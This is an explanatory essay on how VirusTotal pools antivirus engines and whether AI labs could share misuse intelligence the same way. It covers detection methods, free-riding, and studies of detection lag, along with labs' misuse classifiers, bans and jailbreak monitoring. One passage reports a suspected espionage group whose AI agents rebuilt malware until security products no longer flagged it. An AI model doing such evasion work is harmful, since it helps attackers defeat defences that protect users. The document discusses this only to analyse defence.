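# Shared multi-vendor malware scanning as a model for sharing AI misuse intelligence between labs

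## Malware scanners that pool many vendors, and how AI labs police misuse

A shared scanner is an online service that checks a submitted file or web address with the malware detectors of many competing antivirus companies and returns all their results. The best known is VirusTotal, which Google owns. Antivirus companies let VirusTotal use their detectors, and in exchange it sends them files and results. A company whose product missed a piece of malware can then see that its rivals caught it and study the file.

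The companies that develop frontier AI models and serve them to users (labs, for short) need to detect users who write malware with the models or run scams and propaganda campaigns. The large labs have built systems to find and block these users, but each lab relies mostly on its own users' activity. Antivirus companies were once in much the same position, so the labs might be able to adopt their solution.

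### How an antivirus engine recognises malware

An engine is one vendor's detector running inside a shared scanner. It takes a file and returns a verdict, malicious or not, usually with a name for the kind of malware. Most engines combine several methods, which differ mainly in how much an attacker has to change a file to get past them.

The simplest detection method is a list of hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and for practical purposes two different files never share one. Once a vendor knows that a file is malicious, it adds the file's hash to a list, and its engine hashes each new file and looks it up. This is quick and almost never flags a harmless file. But a hash list catches only exact copies, because changing a single byte of the file changes the hash completely.

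Signatures match files more loosely. An analyst looks for something that the variants of a malware family share, such as a stretch of machine code, or an odd error message together with a server address, and writes a rule that matches any file containing it. Many analysts write these rules in YARA, a tool that an engineer at VirusTotal created. One good signature can catch thousands of variants. However, the attacker can still escape by rewriting or encrypting the part that the rule matches, and the analyst needs a sample of the malware before writing a rule.

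Heuristics can catch malware that nobody has seen before, because the engine doesn't need to match a file to a known family. It adds up features that are common in malware and rare elsewhere, such as code that unpacks itself in memory or calls to system functions that record keystrokes, and flags the file if the total is high enough. A machine-learning model now often weighs the features. Heuristics also flag some legitimate software that is built in unusual ways.

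Finally, a vendor can look at what a program does. It runs the program in a sandbox, which is an isolated computer, or monitors it on the customer's machine and stops it if it starts encrypting documents en masse. Behaviour is harder to disguise than code, since ransomware eventually has to encrypt files, but the vendor can observe it only once the program runs. Engines inside a shared scanner are often command-line versions without this behavioural analysis, so a vendor may protect its customers from a file that its own engine on VirusTotal doesn't flag.

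Hashes and signatures work partly by slowing attackers down, because each new detection forces them to rebuild their malware. AI is making that rebuilding faster. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected.

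### Precision and recall

An engine can be wrong in two ways. VirusTotal's *How it works* defines a false positive as a harmless item that one or more scanners detect as malicious. A false negative is a malicious item that the engine fails to detect.

Suppose an engine scans 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 140 files: 90 of the malicious ones and 50 harmless ones. That makes 50 false positives and 10 false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the engine flags:

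precision = 90 / (90 + 50) ≈ 64%

recall = 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%

A vendor can usually trade precision for recall, or the reverse. If it lowers the score at which its heuristics flag a file, recall goes up and precision goes down.

Precision also depends on how rare malware is among the files, which the vendor doesn't control. If only 10 of the 10,000 files are malicious, the same engine with the same error rates flags 9 of them and, as before, about 50 harmless files. Its precision falls to 9/59, or about 15%. The same problem affects anyone who looks for rare wrongdoing in a large, mostly innocent population, and AI labs do this on a larger scale than most.

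All of this assumes that somebody knows which files are malicious, but that is sometimes a matter of opinion. One old prank program only showed a message box and played something embarrassing loudly through the speakers. Some engines on VirusTotal labelled it a trojan, some labelled it a joke, and others did not flag it, and none was clearly wrong.

### Why vendors pooled their engines

A vendor learns about new malware mostly from telemetry, the reports its product sends back from customers' devices, and from files that customers and researchers submit. So what it knows depends on who its customers are. Some malware barely circulates outside one country, and a vendor with few customers there may learn of it late. An attack aimed at a dozen firms may not reach any of a vendor's customers. Having more customers reduces these gaps, but no vendor has every target as a customer.

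VirusTotal came out of Hispasec, a small security company in Málaga, Spain, that had started as a daily email newsletter. In 2002 one of its founders, Bernardo Quintero, proposed building a free website that ran other companies' antivirus products instead of writing a new one. Some of the other partners couldn't see how it would make money, and for several years it didn't. The site opened in June 2004. Vendors licensed their engines to it, and when one vendor's engine missed a malicious file that a rival's had caught, VirusTotal alerted that vendor and sent it the file. By 2008 the site was scanning 1.3 million files a month on 20 machines. Google bought VirusTotal in 2012, and it now belongs to Google's cloud division.

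VirusTotal says it now draws on over 70 services. These include blocklists of web addresses and domains as well as antivirus scanners, so fewer engines examine any one file. The company describes itself as an aggregator that promotes none of the engines it runs. The arrangement probably depends on this neutrality, since vendors are giving their detectors to a third party that also deals with all their competitors.

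### How a lab looks for misuse

A lab's closest equivalent to a scanning engine is a misuse classifier, an automated detector that scores prompts, outputs or whole accounts for signs of misuse. The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) are versions of Claude that have been prompted or specially trained to detect misuse. Several can run at once during a conversation, each monitoring for one kind of harm. They have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without using too much computing power or hindering harmless users. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists a similar mixture of classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists.

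Hash-matching detects known bad files in AI misuse, as it does in antivirus, and in both it misses files that are not on a list. Anthropic compares uploaded images with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material, and runs a separate classifier to detect unlisted images. In the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material, of which 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from the classifier. Most other kinds of misuse have no list of known bad items, because a fraudster, for example, can word the same request differently every time, so labs rely more on classifiers.

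When a classifier detects possible misuse, the first response is usually mild. Anthropic can add instructions to the model's system prompt, the standing text that guides its answers, to steer it away from producing content such as spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer. On ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response, and reserves bans for egregious behaviour. The detectors have become more elaborate as models have become more capable. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on the model's internal activations, and for its successor, Astra, it worked on safeguards that take several conversations into account.

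Labs look across conversations because one message is weak evidence. A request for a polite letter from a law firm about an unpaid fee looks like office work, but four hundred such letters under invented names look like fraud. To find such patterns, Anthropic has a model summarize each interaction and then analyses an account's summaries together, a method it calls hierarchical summarization. In a threat report quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI likewise describes an approach that "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

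Even an account does not always identify the person using it. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report stole a company's keys to an AI service and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account's registered owner was one of the victims.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the next step, in which trained reviewers read a flagged conversation, its surrounding context and the account's behaviour over time. They then decide whether the conversation breaks the rules, needs a closer look or can be dismissed. In its work against child sexual abuse, OpenAI brings in human experts only after a classifier has flagged something. Human review can raise precision a good deal, since a person can recognise a novelist or a journalist where a classifier could not. But it can't improve recall, because the reviewers never see what the classifiers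 missed.

The labs' investigators are responsible for filling that gap. Anthropic's threat intelligence team compares an account's activity with normal usage, checks internal data against outside reporting, and monitors hacker forums and messaging platforms. Anthropic also pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for leaked credentials and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). So the labs already buy some of their knowledge of misuse from elsewhere.

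If the lab decides that a user has broken the rules badly enough, it bans the account. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and it notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, compared with the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. These totals include accounts that broke the terms of service or the rules on which countries may use Claude, so they don't show an eightfold rise in misuse.

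Appeals give only a rough estimate of the share of bans that were wrongful. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in those six months and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 0.4% of all 11.4 million bans, but this figure is right only if everyone who never appealed was rightly banned. The overturned bans are a little over 10% of appeals, which probably overstates the share, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. The true share may well lie between the two figures.

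The last stage is publication. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, and Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) notes that several of the accounts combined the chatbot with other tools, including social media accounts. Anthropic's September report covers seven areas of harm, from cyber operations to biological misuse, and Anthropic hopes it will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. Public reports are a slow way to do this, since the September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted as early as the previous December. It also describes the most notable cases rather than typical ones. Anthropic did share intelligence privately with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", presumably sooner.

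How well the first stage works now affects which models reach the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in November 2026 that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The delay in that headline refers to a separate decision to put off the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the essay that announced both decisions, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risk of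 misuse depends on the safeguards that developers put in place and how they test them.

Those safeguards apply only within each company. A lab can ban all of a fraudster's accounts, but the same person can sign up with a competitor that afternoon. Unless someone warns the second lab, it has to discover the fraud itself, much as each antivirus vendor once had to wait for new malware to reach its own customers. Labs already share some warnings, including through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large labs belong to. A shared misuse service would do routinely for labs what VirusTotal does for antivirus vendors. It would take in a misuse signal from one lab (any information suggesting that someone is using a model to do harm) and let the others check it against their own users.

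## How a submitted file is scanned, shared and paid for

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email with a program disguised as an invoice, and uploads the attachment to VirusTotal to find out whether it is safe. VirusTotal returns a free report within minutes. In effect, it provides the scan in exchange for the file, which it keeps and passes on to antivirus vendors and paying customers.

### From upload to report

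The clerk can upload the file through the website, a desktop program or a browser extension. Companies that submit many files usually write scripts that send them through VirusTotal's API, an interface for other software. VirusTotal gives the website the highest priority of these public routes.

VirusTotal then looks up the file's SHA-256 hash in its database of past scans and forwards the file to the vendors' engines only if the hash isn't there (Abuadbba, Lamont and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques*). If another company uploaded the same attachment last week, the clerk gets the report from that scan. This saves a lot of scanning, but the verdicts may be out of date, because an engine that missed the file last week may detect it now.

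If the hash is new, every suitable engine scans the file. VirusTotal updates the engines' signatures as vendors release new ones. To check a web address, VirusTotal looks it up in its own copies of some vendors' blocklists and queries other vendors' systems.

VirusTotal also runs programs in sandboxes and records what they do, such as which domains they contact, which files they create and which Windows settings they change to survive a restart. This partly makes up for the engines that don't analyse behaviour. For years the sandboxes were mostly VirusTotal's own. VirusTotal's *Malware analysis sandbox aggregation* (2017) announced that the company would pool its partners' sandboxes as it already pooled their engines, starting with one from the Chinese company Tencent that could also run Linux and Android programs.

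Running the file in sandboxes takes up most of the analysis time. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* lists how long each step takes in the company's private service, and the times in the public one are presumably similar. An upload takes 3 seconds on average and choosing a sandbox takes 5. The sandbox runs then take 4 to 15 minutes, and 7 on average. After that, VirusTotal checks the program's network traffic against known attack patterns and extracts the malware's settings from memory, each of which takes 2 to 5 minutes. If these two tasks run side by side, the whole analysis typically takes about 9 to 12 minutes.

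The finished report lists each engine with its verdict and its name for the malware, for example "I-Worm.Allaple.gen". The file's size, type, digital signature and sandbox results appear below the verdicts. If 12 engines flag the file and 48 don't, VirusTotal leaves the clerk to decide how to interpret the result.

### Who gets the file afterwards

VirusTotal stores the file in its corpus and can keep it indefinitely. Under Google Cloud's *SecOps Service Specific Terms*, which now cover VirusTotal, anyone who uploads a file grants Google and its partners a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use and share the contents. A clerk who uploads a genuine invoice by mistake has to use a contact form to ask VirusTotal to delete it.

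The vendors whose engines missed the file benefit most from the upload. VirusTotal's *Historic Privacy Policy* (2022), in effect from January 2023 and since replaced, promised each partner the samples that its own engine had missed and at least one other partner's engine had flagged. In the clerk's case, the 48 vendors that missed the program would all receive it, and their analysts could start writing signatures. Because one detection is enough, a harmless file that a single engine wrongly flags also goes to all the other vendors.

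The vendors also receive the submitter's city and country, and an encrypted identifier instead of a name. They can use the identifier to see whether one submitter has uploaded thirty slightly different versions of the same program. A malware author might do that to test what the engines detect, but an accounts clerk would have little reason to.

Paying customers can search the corpus and download files that other people uploaded. They can also buy a continuous feed of reports. Abuadbba and colleagues used this feed for their research and received a batch of reports every minute on files from around the world.

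VirusTotal (2025) simplified its prices in October 2025. The table shows the four tiers, with free users' rights as they stood in the 2023 policy.

| Who | What they contribute | What they receive | Annual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public user | Uploaded files | Full verdicts on a file; lookups by hash, but no downloads of other people's files | Free |
| Small team or company | Uploaded files | Advanced search, file downloads, private scanning, moderate API use | From $5,000 |
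| Large organisation | Uploaded files, sometimes more | All features, with a high API quota | Depends on size and contribution |
| Antivirus vendor | An engine | A feed of files that its engine missed; discounts on the rest | From free |

VirusTotal's terms of service restrict what users may do with the results. The clerk can see which engines missed the program, but the *Historic Terms of Service* (2021) barred users from publicly attributing a result to a vendor without that vendor's permission, and the current terms repeat the ban. A journalist could therefore write that 48 engines missed the file, but could not name any of their vendors without that vendor's consent. The 2021 terms also prohibited using the service to test antivirus products or try to discredit a vendor. These bans protect vendors from unfair comparisons between cut-down engines, but they also make it harder for outsiders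 to expose a bad engine. Without the bans, a vendor that did poorly would have good reason to withdraw.

Google, which owns VirusTotal, has added restrictions that protect its own business. Customers who build VirusTotal's data into their products may not train AI models on it or use it to compete with Google's security products. VirusTotal doesn't promote any of the engines it hosts, but Google sells security software. If one AI lab ran a shared misuse service, the other labs would have the same worry about its neutrality.

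### Why rivals take part, and why some would rather not

A vendor that contributes an engine has to adapt it to VirusTotal's systems, maintain it, and let rivals and attackers see its verdict on any file they choose. In return it learns what the other engines have found, which means 59 engines' discoveries in exchange for its own if 60 vendors take part. The exchange is less attractive to a vendor whose engine is much better than the rest, because it misses fewer malicious files and so learns less from the others. Even so, a small Vietnamese or Brazilian firm may see a local threat before any of the larger vendors do.

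But a firm would do better still if it could get the others' verdicts without contributing an engine. Suppose that there are 50 firms, that each engine's verdicts are worth 1 unit to every other firm, and that contributing an engine costs 10 units. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. One firm's payoffs are then:

| What the firm does | If the other 49 contribute | If none of them do |
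|---|---|---|
| Contributes an engine | 49 − 10 = 39 | −10 |
| Only uses the verdicts | 49 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the firm is 10 units better off if it uses their verdicts without contributing its own. If all 50 firms do this, there are no verdicts to use, and each firm gets 0 instead of the 39 it could have had. A subscription fee doesn't solve this free-riding problem, because the fee goes to VirusTotal and the other vendors still don't get the subscriber's verdicts.

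If VirusTotal refuses to give verdicts to firms that don't contribute, the payoff for not contributing falls from 49 to 0, and contributing becomes the better choice. More generally, a firm gains by joining when (*n* − 1) × *b* is greater than *c*, where *n* is the number of firms, *b* is the value of each engine's verdicts to every other firm, and *c* is the cost of contributing. A firm may still stay out if it has little use for other firms' verdicts, or if its technology is expensive to adapt.

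Even when non-contributors are excluded, a firm can qualify by contributing an engine that mostly repeats what other engines have found, which adds almost nothing to the pool. Krebs on Security (2015) recounts a test of such copying that the Russian vendor Kaspersky publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and led VirusTotal to believe that Kaspersky detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, other vendors had declared all ten dangerous.

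### The rule of May 2016

By 2016 VirusTotal had a free-riding problem that its older partners would no longer tolerate. VirusTotal announced in *Maintaining a healthy community* (4 May 2016) that any scanning company that wanted antivirus results through the API would have to integrate its own scanner into the public site. New scanners would also need a certification or independent reviews from testers who follow the best practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. VirusTotal also reminded vendors not to copy each other's signatures without checking the files themselves.

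A Reuters report, published by Arab News as *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016), named the offenders that VirusTotal had not. People familiar with the matter expected the rule to affect Cylance, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, all Californian firms that competed with the established antivirus vendors. SentinelOne confirmed that VirusTotal had cut it off against its will.

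The established vendors had pressed for the change. Firms like Symantec, Intel and Trend Micro had products on the most computers and supplied most of the roughly 400,000 suspicious files that VirusTotal received each day. Trend Micro's technology chief, Raimund Genes, complained that new companies were using the service as a "shortcut" without a corresponding investment. Executives on both sides of the dispute told Reuters that some firms relied completely on VirusTotal and wouldn't share their own analysis for fear of being found out. Andreas Marx, who ran the testing company AV-TEST, predicted that detection scores would drop at firms that lost access.

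The firms played down the change. Cylance said it had given up the verdicts two weeks earlier rather than share its technology, and that it hadn't suffered. Palo Alto Networks (2016) told customers it had never relied on other companies' verdicts and would still receive every file sample. The rule withheld only verdicts, so a firm outside the scheme could keep collecting malware and analyse it with its own tools. None of the firms published detection rates from before and after the change, so it is hard to tell how much they had depended on VirusTotal.

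SentinelOne had a more technical objection. Its product monitored programs as they ran on a customer's computer, but VirusTotal was built for scanners that examine files and had no way to connect it. SentinelOne said it had offered to link the two systems and at first heard nothing back. It also described VirusTotal as one of seven outside sources for a secondary feature, and said it had already replaced the feed with another provider's. This suggests that any reciprocity rule puts little pressure on a firm that can buy similar information elsewhere.

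Nevertheless, all four firms contributed an engine within 14 months of the rule, and each had named an AMTSO member to test it or committed to a review by one. CrowdStrike worked with VirusTotal for three months and integrated its machine-learning engine in August 2016 (CrowdStrike, 2016). VirusTotal welcomed it and a day later announced another newcomer, Invincea (VirusTotal, 2016). Menn (2016), in *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative*, reported that Cylance and SentinelOne were still holding out. SentinelOne joined in March 2017, a week after Palo Alto Networks, and Cylance followed in July.

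The rule probably had a lot to do with this, but a young company that claims to be better than older ones also benefits from publicity. CrowdStrike's technology chief, Dmitri Alperovitch, told Menn that it would be helpful for people to see how well the engine worked.

Some firms contributed a less capable scanner than the product they sold. Palo Alto Networks built one just for VirusTotal, which it didn't sell, that compared Windows programs with its list of known malware signatures. SentinelOne had insisted that it was not, and never would be, a "scan engine", but it joined with a machine-learning engine for examining files, which was only one layer of its product. In the payoff comparison, both firms lowered *c* while still receiving everyone else's verdicts. AI labs that had to contribute a misuse classifier to a shared service might likewise hold back their best one.

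VirusTotal kept the rule in the tiers it introduced in October 2025. Security vendors that contribute no detections don't qualify for any tier, and contributors' discounts depend on how much they give.

### Two other ways to make rivals contribute

Antivirus firms exchanged malware long before VirusTotal opened. In the early 1990s, researchers sent virus collections to people they knew personally at other companies, partly because a stranger who asked for live viruses might plan to release them. Vendors later turned many of these arrangements into regular automated feeds, and such exchanges continued alongside VirusTotal.

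Private exchange needs no formal contribution rule, because a firm that sends hundreds of new samples and gets stale ones back can stop sending. The partners also don't have to expose their engines to anyone. However, the arrangement becomes unwieldy as the number of firms grows. Fifty firms exchanging samples directly with one another would need 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 agreements, whereas with a central service each firm needs only one. Private exchange is particularly hard for newcomers, who have few samples to offer and may not know the right people.

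The Cyber Threat Alliance runs a central pool through which security companies share intelligence about attacks. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec set up the alliance in 2014, and it later became an independent non-profit. Members have to submit a minimum amount of intelligence to stay in, so a company can't just pay a fee and read what the others send.

A company whose technology doesn't fit into a file scanner can meet a quota more easily than VirusTotal's rule. But a quota lets members choose what they submit, so a member could fill its quota with routine material and keep its best discoveries for its own customers. An engine on VirusTotal gives a verdict on every file it can scan, including files its vendor would rather have kept quiet about. The vendor can weaken the engine, as some did in 2017, but it can't as easily choose file by file what to share.

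Palo Alto Networks had been a founding member of the alliance for two years when VirusTotal introduced a rule it didn't meet because it had no public engine. Evidently a company can be willing to share what it has found and still not want others to query its detector. An AI lab could likewise send warnings about particular users or scams without letting its competitors run prompts through its classifiers.

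### Paying to keep a file out of the pool

VirusTotal sells private scanning to organisations that want its analysis but can't let other companies have the file. The file never leaves VirusTotal's own systems, and only the customer's organisation can see the report. VirusTotal deletes both after a period the customer can set, usually 24 hours.

A private report includes sandbox results and matches with published detection rules, but no antivirus verdicts. The customer can still use what other people have contributed. If the program contacts a suspicious domain, the report shows how many security vendors have flagged that domain. The customer can also search the public corpus for similar files and see the engines' verdicts on them. A private customer therefore pays, but benefits from the pool without adding to it. VirusTotal asks customers to upload a file publicly if the private scan suggests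 that it is malicious, but doesn't require it.

VirusTotal could probably include antivirus verdicts in private scans. It runs a separate service for software makers, called Monitor, which regularly scans their unreleased programs with antivirus engines to catch false positives and doesn't share the files with the antivirus companies. Leaving verdicts out of private scans therefore looks like a choice, and a sensible one. If they were included, vendors would get no samples in return for the use of their engines. Private verdicts would also help malware authors, who want to know which engines detect a new program before any vendor has a copy. Malware authors have found other scanning services that promise this.

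## What shared samples do for coverage and detection lag

An antivirus vendor can use the files that VirusTotal passes on to find malware that none of its own customers has met, which widens its coverage. It can also learn of other malware sooner, which shortens its detection lag, the time between a threat's first appearance and the vendor's detection of it. Researchers have measured both coverage and lag, but mostly in ways that can't separate the effect of sharing from the effects of everything else that vendors do.

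### Three delays

Suppose that the fake invoice first reaches a victim at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The accounts clerk uploads it at 2 p.m., and no engine flags it. One vendor's engine starts to flag it at 2 p.m. on Wednesday, and the vendor that protects the clerk's company catches up at 2 p.m. the following Monday. That vendor's detection lag is the sum of three delays:

lag = submission delay + first-detection delay + catch-up delay

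7 days 5 hours = 5 hours + 2 days + 5 days

Sharing most directly shortens the delay between one vendor detecting a file and the others catching up. Vendors that receive the file because a rival's engine flagged it don't have to wait for a customer to encounter it, but they still have to analyse it and update their engines.

The first-detection delay is harder to shorten. Sixty engines are more likely than one to recognise a new file immediately. But if all sixty miss it, the verdicts don't distinguish it from the harmless files that arrive the same day. No vendor can then learn of it from a rival's detection, so someone has to search the corpus for it.

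The submission delay lasts until someone who has the file uploads it. VirusTotal's free website makes uploading easy, and vendors can automatically upload suspicious files from their customers' devices, but VirusTotal can't make anyone upload a file.

### How quickly malware reaches VirusTotal

*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on the submission delay. It compares 328 million reports on 235 million files, collected from VirusTotal's paid feed over the year to 20 December 2021, with one large security vendor's telemetry from tens of millions of Windows devices. When that vendor's product meets a file on a device, it sends the file's hash to a central service to check its reputation, so the telemetry records when each file first appeared among the vendor's customers.

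Among new files that appeared in both VirusTotal and the device telemetry and that at least one engine flagged, the median file reached VirusTotal 4.4 hours after it first appeared on a device. The mean delay was 21 days because 12% of the files reached VirusTotal at least three months after they appeared in the telemetry, while only 3% reached it at least three months before.

VirusTotal had 39% of the files before any of the vendor's customers did. Some of this malware had started with other companies' customers, so those files would have given the vendor useful warning. In other cases the malware's author may have uploaded the file before releasing it, so the 39% may not reflect only how fast honest users report malware.

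The median of 4.4 hours excludes files that never reached VirusTotal. The vendor detected 11.9 million malicious files that were missing from the year's feed. Van Liebergen and colleagues looked up a random million of them and found that 89.1% had never been submitted. Scaled up, that is about 10.6 million files, compared with 3.8 million flagged files that appeared in both the feed and the telemetry. So roughly two thirds of the malicious files that this vendor detected never reached VirusTotal.

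The vendor couldn't have uploaded all of these files, because the telemetry contains hashes and other details but not the files. Still, the gap suggests that vendors share only a fraction of the malware they have. The researchers, some of whom worked at the security company Norton, note that other departments make the decisions about sharing.

### Malware that no engine flags at first

Engines recognise much new malware on arrival because it resembles older malware. In the last month of the study, when the team collected reports on harmless files too, at least four engines flagged 41% of new files on their first scan. The 53% that no engine flagged include both harmless files and malware.

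To find some of that missed malware, the team looked for files with no detections on the first scan and at least four on a later one. They found 600,000 over the year, or about 1,600 a day, which was at least 0.3% of all new files. The median time between the two results was 7 days, and only 12% of the files went from no detections to at least four within a day. PDFs were more than twice as common among these files as in the whole feed, possibly because attackers often use malicious PDFs in emails written for a particular victim.

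The 0.3% is probably too low. VirusTotal produced only one report on 82% of the files during the study, so the data wouldn't show whether an engine later learned to detect them. The 7-day figure probably overstates the delay before first detection, because a new detection became visible only when somebody resubmitted the file or requested another scan, and the team waited for four engines to agree rather than one.

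A large pool does give defenders one way to find such files without waiting. VirusTotal calculates a fingerprint of each file's structure, and files built in a similar way often share it. van Liebergen and colleagues grouped files by this fingerprint and found 190,000 files with no detections in groups where several engines had flagged most of the other members. The undetected files are probably malicious too. A single vendor could do the same with its own collection, but a larger pool is more likely to contain known malware that resembles an undetected file.

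Some malware goes undetected even after experts have written about its family. *AndroTruth* (2025) collects Android malware described in technical reports and looks up each sample on VirusTotal. More than 42 engines flagged every sample of the Cookiethief family, but some samples of the Gigabud family had no detections, although some of the stored scans may be out of date.

### How far the other vendors catch up

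Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, a team led from the University of Twente, measured the catch-up delay directly in *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*. They took the 1,500 newest files on MalwareBazaar, a site where security researchers share malware, and retrieved their VirusTotal results every day for 90 days. On the first day, an average of about 64% of engines flagged a file. This rose to almost 69% within 30 days and then stayed flat. If 70 engines scan each file, that is a rise from about 45 detections to 48.

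The gain is small, but the study started late. The files arrived on MalwareBazaar between 10 and 17 November 2023, and the team retrieved its first results on 21 November. Every file had been public for at least four days by then, so vendors may already have done most of their catching up.

The flat period is more informative. Almost a third of engines still didn't flag the average file after 90 days. A lack of samples can't explain this, because vendors had had plenty of time to get a copy. Some engines may not handle that file type, some vendors may rely on behavioural detection that their VirusTotal engine lacks, and some may have decided that the malware wasn't worth the effort. The gap also varied by family. In the team's larger collection of 635,000 files, an average of 72% of engines flagged samples of Emotet, a very common family, but only 39% flagged samples of sLoad, which was also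 common. Older files from Valyria, a rarer family, were detected no better than recent ones.

Users of a shared scanner get a warning as soon as any one vendor detects a file. Haq and colleagues measured this benefit by adding randomly chosen engines one at a time and counting a file as detected if at least one engine flagged it. The median engine detected 72% of samples from the 20 most common families. If engines missed files independently, two such engines would detect 1 − 0.28² ≈ 92% and three about 98%. Real engines tend to miss the same files, so coverage rose more slowly, but it had mostly levelled off by the fifth to seventh engine in the larger collection and by the third to fifth in the smaller one.

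This is mildly encouraging for AI labs, since there are only a handful of large ones. But the simulation used files that researchers had submitted as malware, so it did not measure how many harmless files the extra engines would have flagged.

### How little the sources overlap

Vendors see very different malware, so sharing samples can improve coverage as well as detection speed. The files that appeared in the telemetry made up only 1.8% of the VirusTotal files that at least one engine had flagged, and 1.2% of those that at least four had flagged.

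Studies of threat-intelligence feeds, which are lists of indicators such as file hashes, domains and internet addresses, find much the same. Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes. They defined a feed's exclusive contribution as the share of its entries that appear in none of the others:

exclusive contribution = entries found only in this feed / all entries in this feed

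*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) compared what two of the leading paid threat intelligence services had published about 22 attackers that both claimed to track. Such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim et al., 2024) gathered about 6 million entries from ten public sources that use a standard format called STIX.

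| Study | Sources compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| van Liebergen and colleagues | VirusTotal's feed and one vendor's telemetry | 1.2% to 1.8% of the feed's flagged files |
| Li and colleagues | Eight file-hash feeds | From under 0.01% to 28% of a feed's hashes |
| Bouwman and colleagues | Two paid services, same 22 attackers | 2.5% of file hashes, 2.8% of internet addresses, 4.0% of domains |
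| Jin and colleagues | Ten public sources | 4.1% of entries |

These numbers make a pool look extremely valuable. Suppose each vendor sees a random 2% of all malware. Any two vendors would then have about 2% of their files in common, roughly as in the table, and 60 vendors together would see 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%, of all malware.

But malware doesn't reach vendors at random, and pooling can help much less than this. Li and colleagues tested pooling against a nearly complete list of internet scanners. They monitored a block of over 16 million mostly unused internet addresses, where almost anyone who scans the whole internet for vulnerable machines will eventually show up. Nine feeds that list such scanners together contained under 2% of the scanning addresses seen there, and only about 10% of the more active ones.

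Comparing file hashes also exaggerates the differences between vendors. Many worms and viruses rewrite themselves for each victim, so two vendors can block the same worm and have no hashes in common.

Differences in malware families are also part of the explanation. None of the ten most common Windows families in VirusTotal's feed was among the ten that affected the most devices in the telemetry. Self-copying viruses and worms dominated the feed, while all ten on the devices were unwanted programs such as bundled adware. Eight of the feed's top ten families each appeared on fewer than 2,000 of the vendor's devices. A vendor that learns from VirusTotal therefore learns a great deal about malware that rarely reaches its customers. AI labs that pooled misuse signals would likewise have to avoid judging the pool by the number of signals in it.

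Some threats are specific to one company's product. The largest hash feed that Li and colleagues studied came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, a platform where hundreds of organisations share threat data. VirusTotal had scanned the files behind about half of the feed's hashes without a single detection. The researchers suggest that many of these threats, such as malicious browser extensions, targeted Facebook specifically and didn't concern most antivirus vendors. A trick that works against only one lab's model might likewise be irrelevant to other labs.

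Sharing seems to add most when a threat is new and concerns everyone. During the pandemic, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition collected malicious domains from volunteers. Bouwman and Le Pochat found in *Helping hands* that existing abuse-detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on the coalition's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. Some of the remaining COVID-19 domains may have gone unflagged because they were harmless.

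Defenders don't always want more coverage, either. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence, and few worried about what their services missed. Analysts' time was scarcer than indicators, and they preferred a small, well-chosen list to a long one full of false alarms.

### Whether sharing makes detection faster

None of the delays described so far proves that sharing shortened them. Vendors also learn from their own customers and exchange files privately, and their heuristics improve with every update. If an engine starts to flag the fake invoice five days after a rival's engine did, its analysts may have received the file from VirusTotal or from a customer. Malware that spreads widely also gets more uploads and more detections, whether or not VirusTotal shares samples with vendors.

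A convincing test would compare similar files with and without sharing. VirusTotal could take new malicious files that only one engine flags, send a random half to the other vendors immediately, and withhold the rest for a week. If the other engines began detecting the first half sooner, sharing would be the reason. VirusTotal is unlikely to run this test because it would leave people exposed to known malware for a week. The May 2016 rule could have served as a rough natural experiment if the firms it cut off had published their detection rates.

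The two paid services are rivals that don't pool their data, so comparing them gives some idea of what happens without sharing. When both listed the same indicator, which was rare, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average, and almost never within a week. This comparison rests on only 16 indicators that one service listed first and 28 that the other did. The services also concentrate on skilled attackers, who are harder to find than ordinary criminals, so the delay for the average piece of malware may be much shorter than a month.

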